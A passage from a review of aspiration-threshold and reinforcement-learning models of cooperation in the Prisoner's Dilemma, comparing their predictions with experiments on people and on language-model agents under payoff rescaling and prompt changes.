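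A Bush–Mosteller learner also differs in having a graded probability of cooperating, p. If both actions disappoint it equally, with a stimulus of size s, p changes by s(1 − 2p) on average, the same pull towards one half as in a coexistence state. If both actions satisfy it equally, the average change is zero, but each step makes the agent more likely to repeat its last action. With s = 0.2, p goes from 0.5 to 0.6 after cooperating and to 0.4 after defecting. Over many rounds, this turns undecided agents into near-certain cooperators or defectors, so a population can become fixed in a mix of the two that it did not start with.

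The same learners can cooperate well when each keeps the same partner. Masuda and Nakamura simulated pairs for 100 or 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Cooperation was high if β was above about 2.7 and aspirations did not move too fast. Some cooperation remained, at a somewhat lower level, when agents carried out the wrong action one time in ten. When aspirations moved very slowly (h below about 0.03), the outcome after 1,000 rounds still depended on their starting values.

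An earlier model by Macy and Flache produced much less cooperation. It divides the payoff gap by the largest possible gap, much as Aguilar-Janita and colleagues do. In the example above, that largest gap is 3, so the stimulus has a size of at most one third and the chance of cooperating rises only to 0.67. Masuda and Nakamura attribute the lower cooperation to this weak response. A strong response makes the pair behave almost like two win-stay, lose-shift agents that revise together, which the previous section showed reliably leads to cooperation.

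### When the other action sets the standard

A Q-learner that does not explore keeps its action as long as that action's estimated value exceeds the alternative's. The alternative's estimated value works like a private threshold that the learner can correct by trying the alternative. Aspiration-driven agents in a large population keep cooperating because they do not know what the alternative would earn, and a Q-learner can find this out. In the T = 1.5 game, a learner without memory of past moves eventually finds that defecting earns 0.5 more than cooperating, and from then on it cooperates only when it explores. If it picks a random action one time in ten, it cooperates 5 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent under the threshold rule with m = 0.5 and θ = 0.1.

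Two memoryless Q-learners can still end up partly cooperative. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque and colleagues, 2023) summarises earlier results for an averaged version of the algorithm. In that version, mutual defection is always an equilibrium and full cooperation never is. For some exploration rates and payoffs, there is also an equilibrium where both actions have the same estimated value. This equilibrium resembles the threshold-pinned state, except that the value of the other action replaces m.

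Agents that remember the last round can learn much more. Bertrand and colleagues study self-play, in which both agents use and update the same table of estimates, one for each action after each of the four possible outcomes. The agents start by always defecting, but with optimistic estimates for cooperation. Learning then goes through three phases:

1. Both defect, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls until it drops below the untouched estimate for cooperating.
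2. Both cooperate after mutual defection but still defect after mutual cooperation, so they alternate. The estimate for defecting after mutual cooperation falls.
3. Cooperating after mutual cooperation now looks better. Both do so from then on, which completes win-stay, lose-shift.

Bertrand and colleagues prove that, without exploration, the agents switch from constant defection to a cooperative policy for a range of initial estimates. With exploration, they make the switch with high probability if α and the exploration rate are small enough. The optimistic estimates have the same function as high initial aspirations in the S-algorithm, since in both cases the agents try something else only after mutual defection yields less than the estimate or aspiration.

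In experiments with 100 runs of 2,000 steps per setting, small learning and exploration rates made cooperation likely. When agents took the inferior action one time in five, no run led to cooperation. Bertrand and colleagues also trained a small neural network, first for 500 steps against a random opponent and then against itself with declining exploration. The network reached win-stay, lose-shift after about 6,000 steps.

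For such learners, win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if defecting does not pay over the next two rounds. A defector earns T and then P instead of R twice, so with little exploration the condition is

δ > (T − R)/(R − P).

In the T = 1.5 game, δ must exceed 0.5. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, δ would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. Two agents with a threshold of 2 still cooperate in the second game because the threshold rule does not use the payoff they would get by defecting.

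Self-play is a strong assumption, since two companies' agents would not share a table. Meylahn and Schäfer simulated two separate Q-learners that never stop exploring. Such learners cannot freeze, so the researchers measured how much of the time each pair of strategies was in use. They predicted that win-stay, lose-shift would outlast constant defection if its smallest gap between the two estimates was larger, because random fluctuations would then take longer to reverse the order. With little exploration, this requires

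δ > (T + P − R − S)/(R − P).

Cooperation requires δ to exceed 1 in the T = 1.5 game and 1.5 in the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, so defection should dominate in both at any δ. In a milder dilemma with payoffs of 1, 0.9, 0.1 and 0, δ needs to exceed only 0.25.

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the full version of this formula on 13,680 combinations of payoffs and learning settings, with ten runs of 200 million rounds for each. They scored it with the macro F1 measure, on which 1 is perfect and always predicting the same outcome gives at most 0.5. The formula scored about 0.95 at predicting whether mutual defection would take up more than half the time, but only 0.6 to 0.7 for mutual cooperation. In the region between mutual defection and mutual cooperation, one agent often exploits the other, and the agents share the two roles evenly over time. The formula therefore predicts where defection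 stops dominating, but not reliably where cooperation starts to dominate.

In preliminary tests with lower learning and exploration rates, runs that began from different estimates still differed after 200 million rounds. These learners are metastable in the same sense as a noisy threshold population, even though every strategy that is a best reply to some other strategy keeps recurring in the long run.

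A 2026 survey, *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, maps how outcomes for two Q-learners vary with their learning rate and the weight they give future rewards. The map has separate regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection. The corresponding map for a threshold population would have m and θ on its axes, and neither has an exact counterpart in a Q-learner.

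### Why a baseline is not an aspiration

A single policy-gradient step resembles an aspiration rule when the baseline is a running average of the agent's own payoffs, because a payoff below that average makes the agent less likely to repeat its action. Over many steps, however, the baseline's effect cancels out. An agent that cooperates 80 percent of the time takes many small steps after cooperating and a few large ones after defecting, because each step is proportional to the probability of the action it did not take. Since 0.8 × 0.2 equals 0.2 × 0.8, raising the baseline pushes the agent equally toward cooperation and defection.

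What remains is the difference between the payoffs of the two actions. In Russell and colleagues' model, the probability of cooperating, x, changes on average at the rate

dx/dt = 2αx²(1 − x)²·ΔG,

where ΔG is the expected payoff from cooperating minus that from defecting, added up over the rounds of an episode. A high baseline therefore cannot create a coexistence state, though it does affect how much individual steps vary. In a well-mixed dilemma ΔG is negative and x falls from any start. The fall can be slow enough to look like freezing, since an agent with x = 0.99 changes about 640 times more slowly than one with x = 0.5.

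Russell and colleagues prove that defection takes over on average, whether agents always change partners or keep the same partner for an episode. Keeping the same partner does not help cooperation because these agents do not react to each other's moves within an episode.

Cooperation can grow if partners stay together only after both have cooperated, because an agent that cooperates then has a better chance of keeping a good partner. This helps only if some partners are better than others, so the condition depends on the variance of x across the population. For two-round episodes, the condition is b × variance > 2c, where b is the payoff for mutual cooperation and c is the gain from defecting. The variance of a probability cannot exceed 1/4, so b must be more than eight times c. The paper says four times, which does not follow from its own equation. Longer episodes relax the requirement,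 but even then the average dynamics do not lead to full cooperation, because agents' differences never disappear completely.

Differences between agents also decide the outcome in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, by Wolfe and Plotkin (2026). Their learners follow the exact gradient of their payoff against the whole population. Each learner cooperates with one probability after its partner cooperates (its reciprocity) and another after its partner defects (its forgiveness). Cooperating more raises a learner's payoff against a given partner only if that partner's reciprocity exceeds its forgiveness by more than the cost of cooperation divided by its benefit.

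Wolfe and Plotkin simulated 2,500 agents with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.5. When every agent had a learning rate of 0.2, all of them ended up defecting. When learning rates ranged from 0.01 to 0.39 with the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, which always returns cooperation and here forgives about half of all defections. Forgiveness collapsed first in both cases. In the mixed population, however, slow learners still had high reciprocity after the collapse, which made it profitable for the others to cooperate again.

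A spread of learning rates affected cooperation among reinforcement learners, whereas a spread of thresholds had no effect on the weak-selection prediction for aspiration-driven agents. Varied learning rates also protected cooperation once it was established. In 500 simulations of each kind, populations with varied rates always recovered from random disturbances, and those with a uniform rate never did. Small random errors in the updates could replace the spread of learning rates in a large population, but not in an isolated pair.

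These populations have an abrupt transition between cooperation and defection, though no threshold causes it. With 1,000 agents, a sharp boundary separated the combinations of benefit, cost and learning-rate spread that led to cooperation from those that led to defection. With ten agents, the same combinations often gave mixed results.

### Learners on networks and among imitators

At high noise, the network does not affect which strategy is more common among aspiration-driven agents. For Q-learners, the number of neighbours can matter. *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning* (2026) reports simulations on lattices and scale-free networks in which cooperation was highest when agents had information from about three or four neighbours.

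Results for mixed populations are less consistent. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be a Double-Edged Sword for Cooperation on Higher-Order Networks*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) mixed reinforcement learners with Fermi imitators on hypergraphs, where one link can join a group of agents. The learners reduced cooperation when the dilemma was weak and increased it when the dilemma was strong. A plausible reason is that imitators cooperate well on their own in a weak dilemma, so the learners' experimentation only disrupts them, but in a strong dilemma they need the new cooperators it introduces.

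Huang, Cao and Wang (2020), in *Learning enables adaptation in cooperation for multi-player stochastic games*, found the opposite pattern, with learning raising cooperation in weak dilemmas and lowering it in strong ones. They compared whole populations under different rules instead of mixing learners with imitators, and their game changed with the agents' behaviour. All agents also shared one policy and judged each payoff partly against a running average of earlier ones, which is close to a shared aspiration level that moves. Because the two studies differ in so many ways, neither supports a general claim that learners help or harm cooperation.

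### Would a threshold rule survive competition?

In a large well-mixed population, a threshold high enough to support cooperation puts the agent that has it at a disadvantage. In the T = 1.5 game with m = 0.5 and θ = 0.1, a third of the agents cooperate. A newcomer with a threshold of 0.25 would cooperate only 8 percent of the time and earn 0.46 per encounter, while the others earn 0.33. Under the plain rule, an agent with a lower threshold always cooperates less against the same population, so it earns more whatever threshold the others have. If agents with higher long-run payoffs spread, thresholds fall and cooperation drops towards the 0.7 percent that introspective agents reach.

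Fixed partners change the incentives because defection then has consequences for the defector. *Evolution of cooperation facilitated by reinforcement learning with adaptive aspiration levels* describes 500 agents who each play 200 rounds against every other agent, with payoffs of 5, 4, 2 and 0. More successful agents pass on their initial aspiration and the speed h at which it adapts. When thresholds are fixed, a population whose thresholds all lie between P and R resists newcomers with other thresholds, but so does a population with thresholds between S and P, in which agents mostly defect. Selection can raise fixed thresholds to P but no higher.

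Agents with adaptive aspirations can get past this point. After an accidental move, two agents with low aspirations can both come to expect more than P and start to cooperate. In five simulations, where at most one agent's settings changed per generation, the average h first passed 0.1 after about 26,000 generations, and the average initial aspiration passed P after about 380,000. Cooperation still evolved when learning had a moderate cost, and h then fell again once agents had high aspirations from the start. However, when one move in ten was an error, agents with thresholds just below P could invade the cooperators.

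Masuda and Nakamura tested their learner against a wider range of strategies by placing 25 learners among about 2,600 agents whose fixed strategies depended on the last round, and letting agents copy more successful ones. The learners took over in both published runs, partly because they adjust to their partner. They earned over 4.5 per round from unconditional cooperators and about 1 from unconditional defectors, both close to the best possible. Against tit-for-tat they earned only about 2.5, although steady cooperation would have earned 3. None of the competitors was a Q-learner or a policy-gradient learner.

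*Evolution of noisy learning in games* (Couto, Santos and Hilbe, 2025) examines how closely learners should follow payoffs. Paired players learn by introspection, comparing each payoff with what their other action would have earned, and their sensitivity to payoffs, β = 1/θ, evolves. In most Prisoner's Dilemmas, β rises without limit. More sensitive learners defect more and earn more than their partners, but the population's average payoff falls. The exception is when the temptation to defect on a cooperator is small, because occasional cooperation can then lead the partner to cooperate too.

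In other games, noise can be an advantage. In one Snowdrift game, the sensitivity β settled at 5.58. The noisier of two learners more readily leaves the outcome that gives it the lower payoff, and the more sensitive one then gives way. In a Stag Hunt, β rose to 3.01, after which the population split into near-random learners and highly sensitive ones, and average payoffs eventually improved. Couto and colleagues also found games with a finite best sensitivity under four other learning rules, two of them forms of reinforcement learning, but did not test an aspiration rule.

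The learner's objective can evolve too. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021), agents that adopt a new strategy only if it raises their own payoff compete with agents that also pursue another objective. As the title indicates, the selfish rule is not stable in that competition. A threshold agent is also selfish in this sense, since it responds only to its own payoff, but it stops looking for improvements once that payoff meets its threshold.

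## What people and language-model agents do after a poor payoff

An agent that follows a threshold rule must switch moves more often after low payoffs than after high ones, so experimenters can test for such a rule even though they see only the agent's moves and payoffs. A low threshold fits people's choices fairly well, but a rule without a threshold fits them about equally well. Language models also react to the last round, but the switching data for 2026 models suggest that they respond more to their partner's move than to their own payoff. For some models, one line in the prompt affects their choices far more than the last payoff does.

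### Which outcomes reveal a threshold

In each round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent earns T, R, P or S, then either repeats its action or switches. The table shows its next action under three rules. Win-stay, lose-shift requires an aspiration threshold between P and R, the low-threshold rule uses one between S and P, and tit-for-tat copies the partner's last action.

| Last payoff | What happened | Win-stay, lose-shift | Low threshold | Tit-for-tat |
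|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | agent defected, partner cooperated | defects | defects | cooperates |
| R | both cooperated | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| P | both defected | cooperates | defects | defects |
| S | agent cooperated, partner defected | defects | defects | defects |

Win-stay, lose-shift and tit-for-tat differ only after T and P, so a report that agents cooperate with cooperators and retaliate when exploited is consistent with both rules. The low-threshold rule is even harder to tell from tit-for-tat because the two differ only after T.

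With noise and any fixed threshold m, an agent switches most often after S, then P, then R, and least often after T. The log odds of switching are (m − π)/θ, where π is the payoff. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 for T, R, P and S, m = 2 and θ = 1, an agent would switch 88 percent of the time after S, 73 percent after P, 27 percent after R and 5 percent after T. Because the rule has only two unknowns, m and θ, to fit four switching rates, observed rates can contradict it. A tit-for-tat agent violates the predicted order because it switches after T, the highest payoff.

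Getting enough rounds that end in T or P is difficult because two steady cooperators produce only R. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) describes a design in which models play against 13 fixed strategies, including one that always defects and one that chooses at random. Against constant defection, a win-stay, lose-shift agent alternates between its two actions, while a tit-for-tat agent soon defects every time. Neither agent ever earns T against constant cooperation if it starts by cooperating.

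An experimenter can also give a language model an invented history. In *Interpretable Risk Mitigation in LLM Agent Systems*, Chojnacki (2025) gave the small open model Gemma-2B all 64 possible histories of a three-round game and measured the probability of each action in round four. Each of the four possible outcomes is the last round of 16 histories. Chojnacki wanted to learn how to steer the model, but the same design would directly measure switching after T and P. It would also show whether the first two rounds affect the choice. They shouldn't if an agent compares only its latest payoff with a fixed threshold.

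An experimenter needs about 390 rounds ending in P and 390 ending in T to distinguish a 60 percent switching rate after P from a 50 percent rate after T, assuming a 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. A ten-round game gives each player only nine chances to switch.

### What rescaling the payoffs adds

An agent whose moves always fit win-stay, lose-shift may not be comparing payoffs with a threshold. It could instead be following a rule about moves, cooperating if both agents made the same move last round and defecting otherwise. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* defines its win-stay, lose-shift opponent by this rule, without reference to payoffs.

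Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number can separate the two. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, did this with a game in which agents try to keep their penalties low. The basic penalties are 0 for exploiting a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 6 for mutual defection and 10 for being exploited. As payoffs, these are T = 0, R = −2, P = −6 and S = −10. The researchers used ten multipliers between 0.01 and 1,000. An agent with a fixed threshold of −4 and no noise would change its behaviour three times over that range:

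| Multiplier | Payoffs that fall short of −4 | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 to 0.25 | none | always repeats its last action |
| 0.5 | S | cooperates until exploited, then keeps defecting |
| 1 and 2 | P and S | follows win-stay, lose-shift |
| 5 to 1,000 | R, P and S | repeats its action only after exploiting its partner |

An agent whose threshold grew in proportion to the payoffs would follow win-stay, lose-shift at every payoff scale. An agent that responded only to moves would do the same. Behaviour that doesn't change when the payoffs are rescaled therefore rules out a fixed threshold near the payoffs, but not a relative one.

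Noise complicates the test because multiplying the payoffs and m by 10 while the noise θ stays the same has the same effect as dividing θ by 10. Even an agent with a relative threshold would therefore follow it more strictly at large scales. Its behaviour stays the same only if θ is also multiplied by 10. The normalising factor in Aguilar-Janita and colleagues' model has this effect, provided that m grows with the payoffs.

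### How well a threshold describes people

Experiments on lattices provide the closest human comparison. In 2010, Traulsen and colleagues arranged people on a virtual lattice to measure how they update their strategies. Spontaneous strategy changes, which copying could not explain, were more frequent than many models had assumed. In the same year, Grujić and colleagues studied 169 volunteers and described a common pattern as moody conditional cooperation. People who had just cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if many of their neighbours had cooperated, but people who had just defected did not respond in this way.

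A threshold can produce such a pattern even if agents never look at their neighbours' moves, because cooperating neighbours raise the payoffs of cooperators and defectors alike, and well-paid agents repeat their last move. The next table gives the chance that an agent with four neighbours cooperates in the next round of a Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 1.5, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −0.5, at θ = 0.1.

| Cooperating neighbours | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
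|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 0.5, after cooperating | 0% | 0.2% | 8% | 78% | 99% |
| m = 0.5, after defecting | 99% | 78% | 8% | 0.2% | 0% |
| m = −0.1, after cooperating | 2% | 44% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| m = −0.1, after defecting | 27% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In 2016, Ezaki and colleagues showed that learners with a fixed aspiration level reproduce both moody and ordinary conditional cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma and in public goods games. Their learners behaved like a noisy version of grim trigger rather than win-stay, lose-shift, which corresponds to the low threshold in the last two rows. People who learn this way would tolerate mutual defection, so the human evidence gives little support to the threshold between P and R that works best for a pair.

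In 2017, Horita and colleagues found that reinforcement-learning models described people's choices in new data about as accurately as a model of moody conditional cooperation did. A rule about one's own payoff and a rule about other people's moves can therefore fit the same data. Rescaling the payoffs could help distinguish the two rules, but with people it also changes how much money is at stake. In a review of experiments with real stakes, Han and colleagues describe the effects as usually modest and dependent on the task.

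### Sorting language models into strategies

Researchers have tried to infer language models' rules by matching their play to textbook strategies. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, trained a neural network on artificial games between agents that always cooperate, always defect, play tit-for-tat or follow win-stay, lose-shift. The network was about 94 percent accurate when 5 percent of moves were errors. They then applied it to ten-round games played by models from 2024 and kept only the labels it gave a probability above 0.9. Win-stay, lose-shift accounted for 46.5 percent of the labels for Llama 3.1 405B, 34.1 percent for GPT-4o, 29.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 24.3 percent for Mistral Large.

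These shares probably overstate how often the models followed the rule. Huynh and colleagues counted a game under every strategy it fitted, and a game with ten rounds of mutual cooperation fits three of the four. The classifier also had no label for other rules, such as grim trigger or repeating the last action.

A later study by an overlapping team shows how weak such labels can be. Han and colleagues tested Grok 4.20, Qwen3 235B, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.4 Nano, with each model playing ten-round games against a copy of itself. These five models made 200,000 decisions, and an appendix adds a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Each game produced one record per agent, for a total of 24,000 records across the six models. The classifier labelled 2,972 of them win-stay, lose-shift, but 97 percent of those matched none of the four strategies exactly. Only about 70 matched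 win-stay, lose-shift and no other strategy. Han and colleagues therefore treat the labels as resemblances and don't claim that the models follow the strategies.

Huynh and colleagues also had three agents play a ten-round public goods game. Each agent could keep 10 points or contribute them, and the multiplier was 1.1, 2 or 2.9. If nobody contributes, each agent's net payoff is 0, so any threshold above 0 would make all three dissatisfied and they would start contributing again. Instead, cooperation fell over the rounds and the agents increasingly made the same non-cooperative choice. But they knew when the game would end, so they may have been looking ahead to the last round instead of reacting to their payoffs.

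### How six recent models switch

Han and colleagues also published data that allow a direct test of the threshold rule. For each model, they estimated how much the chance of cooperating depends on the partner's last move, the agent's own last move and whether the two moves matched. Adding and subtracting these estimates gives the two differences in switching below, in percentage points. A threshold rule requires both differences to be positive, while under tit-for-tat the first is negative and the second positive.

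| Model | Defectors: switching after P minus switching after T | Cooperators: switching after S minus switching after R |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −7 | +42 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −9 | +19 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −15 | +19 |
| Grok 4.20 | −18 | +20 |
| Qwen3 235B | +1 | −18 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | +34 | 0 |

The first four models lean towards tit-for-tat. Like a threshold agent, they are more likely to stop cooperating after being exploited, but they are also more likely to stop defecting after defection has earned them the best payoff. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite behaves like a threshold agent after defecting, but after cooperating it is equally likely to switch whether or not it was exploited. Qwen3 is more likely to stop cooperating after mutual cooperation than after being exploited.

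On average, none of the six switches in the order that a threshold requires. The averages may exaggerate the resemblance to tit-for-tat, because they combine different languages, payoff scales and prompts. If some of these conditions make both agents more cooperative, a defector whose partner cooperated is more likely to be in one of them, and so more likely to cooperate next time whatever its partner did. Individual agents could still follow a threshold in particular conditions.

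In all six models, an agent's own last move had a larger effect on its next move than its partner's last move did. Satisfied agents repeating their moves could produce this pattern, but so could the prompt, which told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish. If half the agents always cooperated and half always defected, each agent's last move would perfectly predict its next one, even though no agent was reacting to anything.

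### Cooperation that changes before any payoff arrives

Both teams found that rescaling the payoffs changed how much the models cooperated. Huynh and colleagues used multipliers of 0.1, 1 and 10 in English and Vietnamese, with 40 games per setting. GPT-4o became more selfish as payoffs shrank, while Mistral Large defected more as they grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku showed no clear trend, but it seemed to misread the task and maximise its penalties in Vietnamese at the smallest scale. Huynh and colleagues' paper once lists the payoffs in the wrong order, treating penalties as rewards. Han and colleagues corrected this in their description of the same game.

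The 2026 models varied too, and Grok 4.20 varied most. The last two columns give the gap, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest cooperation rates across the ten scales.

| Model | Lowest cooperation | Highest cooperation | Gap on the opening move | Gap in rounds 2–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% | 18.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% | 30.5 | 23.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% | 36.7 | 19.4 |
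| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% | 5.0 | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% | 76.2 | 62.2 |

This gap does not show that the models use a fixed threshold, because on the opening move an agent has no payoff to compare with one. In four of the five models, the gap was larger on the opening move than afterwards. Part of that difference is sampling error, since the later rounds had nine times as many decisions, but Grok's gap of 76 points is far too large for that explanation. The models must be reacting to the numbers in the instructions.

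Grok's pattern is hard to explain with a fixed threshold. It mostly defects at the smallest scales and cooperates overwhelmingly at the largest, where each agent loses 2,000 per round of mutual cooperation. If the threshold were low enough to make that loss acceptable, every payoff at the small scales would be acceptable too, so the threshold would give Grok no reason to defect there.

Han and colleagues suggest several possible causes, including how models represent small numbers and the parts of the prompt that stay the same when the payoffs change. In a check with Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, adding a decimal place changed cooperation by about one percentage point, while raising the multiplier from 0.1 to 1 changed it by almost ten points. Number formatting therefore explains little of the effect, at least in that model.

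A better test would take games with the same opening moves and compare how often players switch after each outcome at different scales. Han and colleagues have published their game records, so other researchers could run this test without collecting new data.

For comparison, they calculated how imitation would spread four strategies under the same payoffs. In a population of 100 imitators with a 5 percent error rate, the share that always defects rises from 27 percent at the smallest scale to 100 percent at the largest. Among the five models, the share of games labelled "always defect" falls from 44 to 28 percent. Imitation therefore predicts the effect of scale no better than a fixed threshold does.

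### People and models in the same games

*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) compared people with six models from 2024 and early 2025 in Rock-Paper-Scissors. The next choice depended measurably on the last result for 36 of 90 people and in 63 of 126 model runs. The test counts any kind of dependence, so not all of these can be threshold agents. Some people, for instance, changed their choice after winning and kept it after losing.

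The models reacted more uniformly. After a loss, many of them switched more than 60 percent of the time to the option that their previous choice would have beaten. An aspiration rule can explain why an agent abandons a losing choice, but it doesn't determine which of the two alternatives the agent chooses next. The two Claude models also often switched after winning, which a threshold rule does not allow if a win is satisfactory.

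People also adjusted to an opponent's habits better than the models did. Against a program that usually changed its choice after winning and kept it after losing, people on average won 6.4 more rounds than they lost, while the models on average lost 6.4 more than they won.

Zheng and colleagues described the same one-round Prisoner's Dilemma in two ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated 37.5 percent of the time when told that the game had one round, and every time when told that the chance of another round was zero. People cooperated about 10 percent of the time under both descriptions. A model based only on payoffs and thresholds cannot explain the change in Claude's cooperation, because the payoffs were identical.

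Chojnacki compared the open model Mixtral 8x7B with win-stay, lose-shift, in 250 games of up to 50 rounds against opponents that defected at random. The payoffs were 7, 5, 3 and 0. In the long run, a win-stay, lose-shift agent defects half the time against any such opponent that ever defects. Suppose it defects with probability d and its opponent with probability q. It defects next whenever the two moves differed, so its new probability is

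d(1 − q) + (1 − d)q,

which equals d only when d = 1/2. Mixtral instead defected more as its opponent did, and above q = 0.5 it mostly defected every time. A threshold below 3 would explain this part of the result, since mutual defection would then satisfy the agent.

When the opponent always cooperated, Mixtral's games formed two groups, with defection rates of around 20 and 80 percent. Chojnacki contrasts this with the single rate in the win-stay, lose-shift simulation, but that rule gives a single rate here only if all games open with the same move. An agent that opens with defection earns 7 and keeps defecting, while one that opens with cooperation earns 5 and keeps cooperating. Chojnacki also observes that Mixtral often defected in the first few rounds and then switched to cooperation because its opponent was cooperating. This is better evidence against a threshold, since Mixtral gave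 up a payoff of 7, the highest available.

Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2025), in *Nicer than Humans*, found that the older models Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 rarely retaliated when their opponent defected less than 30 percent of the time. A threshold for average payoffs could produce this tolerance, whereas an agent that judged each payoff separately would react to single defections. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a cooperator gets 3 when its partner cooperates and 0 when its partner defects. If the partner defects 30 percent of the time, the cooperator averages 2.1, which is still above a threshold of 2.

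Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, had five small open models play 100-round games and compared the results with an earlier human experiment. People cooperated 56.1 percent of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5 percent when partners changed. Theory predicts such a drop for win-stay, lose-shift agents that revise together, though other kinds of reciprocity would also produce it. Most of the models did not cooperate less with changing partners, and Phi's cooperation rose from 28 to 50 percent. The models' setting differed slightly from the human one, because each model read that its opponent would change and then played against an agent without memory.

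Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions and earned 3 points each time. It never received a poor payoff, so those 200 rounds cannot show what it would do after one.

Findings on how well language-model agents adapt depend heavily on the test. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered agents in a tournament with 240 classical strategies and reports that they noticed a change in an opponent's strategy within a few rounds. Zheng and colleagues found poor adaptation, but the two studies used different games, opponents and models, which may explain the conflict. Singh describes the agents as nice, quick to retaliate and generous, which are all ways of responding to a partner's moves.

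### What changes between rounds in a deployment

In most of these experiments, the model itself doesn't change during a game. *FAIRGAME* (Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues, 2025) describes the software used in both payoff-scaling studies. In each round, the software writes a new prompt containing the rules, the payoffs and the history so far, and the model chooses an action. Since only the prompt changes between rounds, any threshold must come from how the model responds to the prompt, and a different prompt could produce a different threshold.

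One line in the prompt about an agent's character can affect its behavior more than the outcome of the last round. Han and colleagues told each agent either that it was cooperative or that it was selfish. When the multiplier was 0.25 or more, the "cooperative" line raised cooperation by 21 percentage points in Claude Haiku 4.5 but lowered it by 68 points in Qwen3. At the two smallest multipliers, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish. An operator who rewrites a prompt after poor results therefore cannot assume that the agent's behavior will change in the intended direction.

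Information about the partner in an agent's prompt can also matter. In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models cooperated as much with a stranger whose choices were correlated with their own as with a copy of themselves. An aspiration-driven agent would ignore this information because it uses only its own payoff.

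A program outside the model can also decide when an agent changes strategy. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies*, Warnakulasuriya, Dissanayake and colleagues (2025) simulated eight Llama 3 70B agents who met for meals, split the bill and could order a cheap or an expensive dish. Each agent's prompt contained a strategy, such as cooperating and punishing those who do not. After every meal, the program compared the agent's payoff with another agent's and used the Fermi function to decide whether the first agent would adopt the second's strategy.

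The agents always chose dishes in line with their assigned strategies. When the researchers let the language model set the cost of punishment, agents that defected until punished took over. When the researchers set the cost of being punished at three or six times the cost of punishing, cooperative strategies spread instead. They ran only six simulations of ten meals each. A designer could easily adapt their method to impose an aspiration rule, by replacing the other agent's payoff in the formula with a fixed m. The threshold model would then describe the changes of strategy because the designer had built it in, whatever the language model would have done by itself.

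Operators may also replace agents that do badly instead of changing their strategies. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write complete strategies, which GPT-4o turned into Python programs. The programs played matches of 1,000 rounds, and a Moran process then replaced some agents with copies of others. This is closer to imitation than to aspiration, since even an agent with a high payoff could be replaced.

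Some of the programs contained something like a threshold. Claude's strategies often compared the agent's running total with its opponent's, a standard similar to one in Posch's model. Some of Claude's aggressive strategies tried cooperating after several rounds of mutual defection in a row, as a patient threshold agent might. Anyone can find the threshold in such a program by reading it before deployment, instead of inferring it from thousands of moves.

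If an operator retrains a model on its results, the behaviour of reinforcement learners becomes the better guide to what it will do. An operator can also alter a model while it is running. Chojnacki changed the internal activity of Llama 3 8B along a direction associated with good and bad faith, and average defection over the 64 histories fell from 75 to 47 percent. The payoffs and histories stayed the same, so an aspiration threshold did not contribute to the drop.

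None of these experiments gave language-model agents a shared threshold or estimated one from the agents' play, so they cannot confirm the freezing, the jumps or the one-half limit in such agents.

The rule would best fit a deployment in which a central program, often called an orchestrator, applies it. Suppose a company runs several hundred agents that all use the same overloaded online service. Each agent is set either to wait after a refused request or to retry immediately. Retrying immediately helps that agent but slows the service for everyone. Every hour, the orchestrator switches the setting of any agent that has completed less than 90 percent of its tasks.

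These agents follow an aspiration rule with m = 0.9, however sophisticated the models inside them are. Their measured completion rates are noisy because the number of tasks is limited. An agent that completes 92 percent of its tasks in the long run would score below 90 percent about 20 percent of the time if the orchestrator looked at 50 tasks, but only about 5 percent of the time if it looked at 500. A longer measurement has much the same effect as a smaller θ. The orchestrator also sets the timing, by changing the failing agents all at once or one by one.

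The fit gets worse if the orchestrator gives failing agents the settings of the most successful one, because that is imitation, or if agents remember particular partners, negotiate with them or have more than two settings. Scores in different units would also cause problems, as they do for unequal partners who share a threshold. A company could test the fit by checking in its logs whether agents change their settings more often after low scores than after high ones, and whether this holds for both settings.
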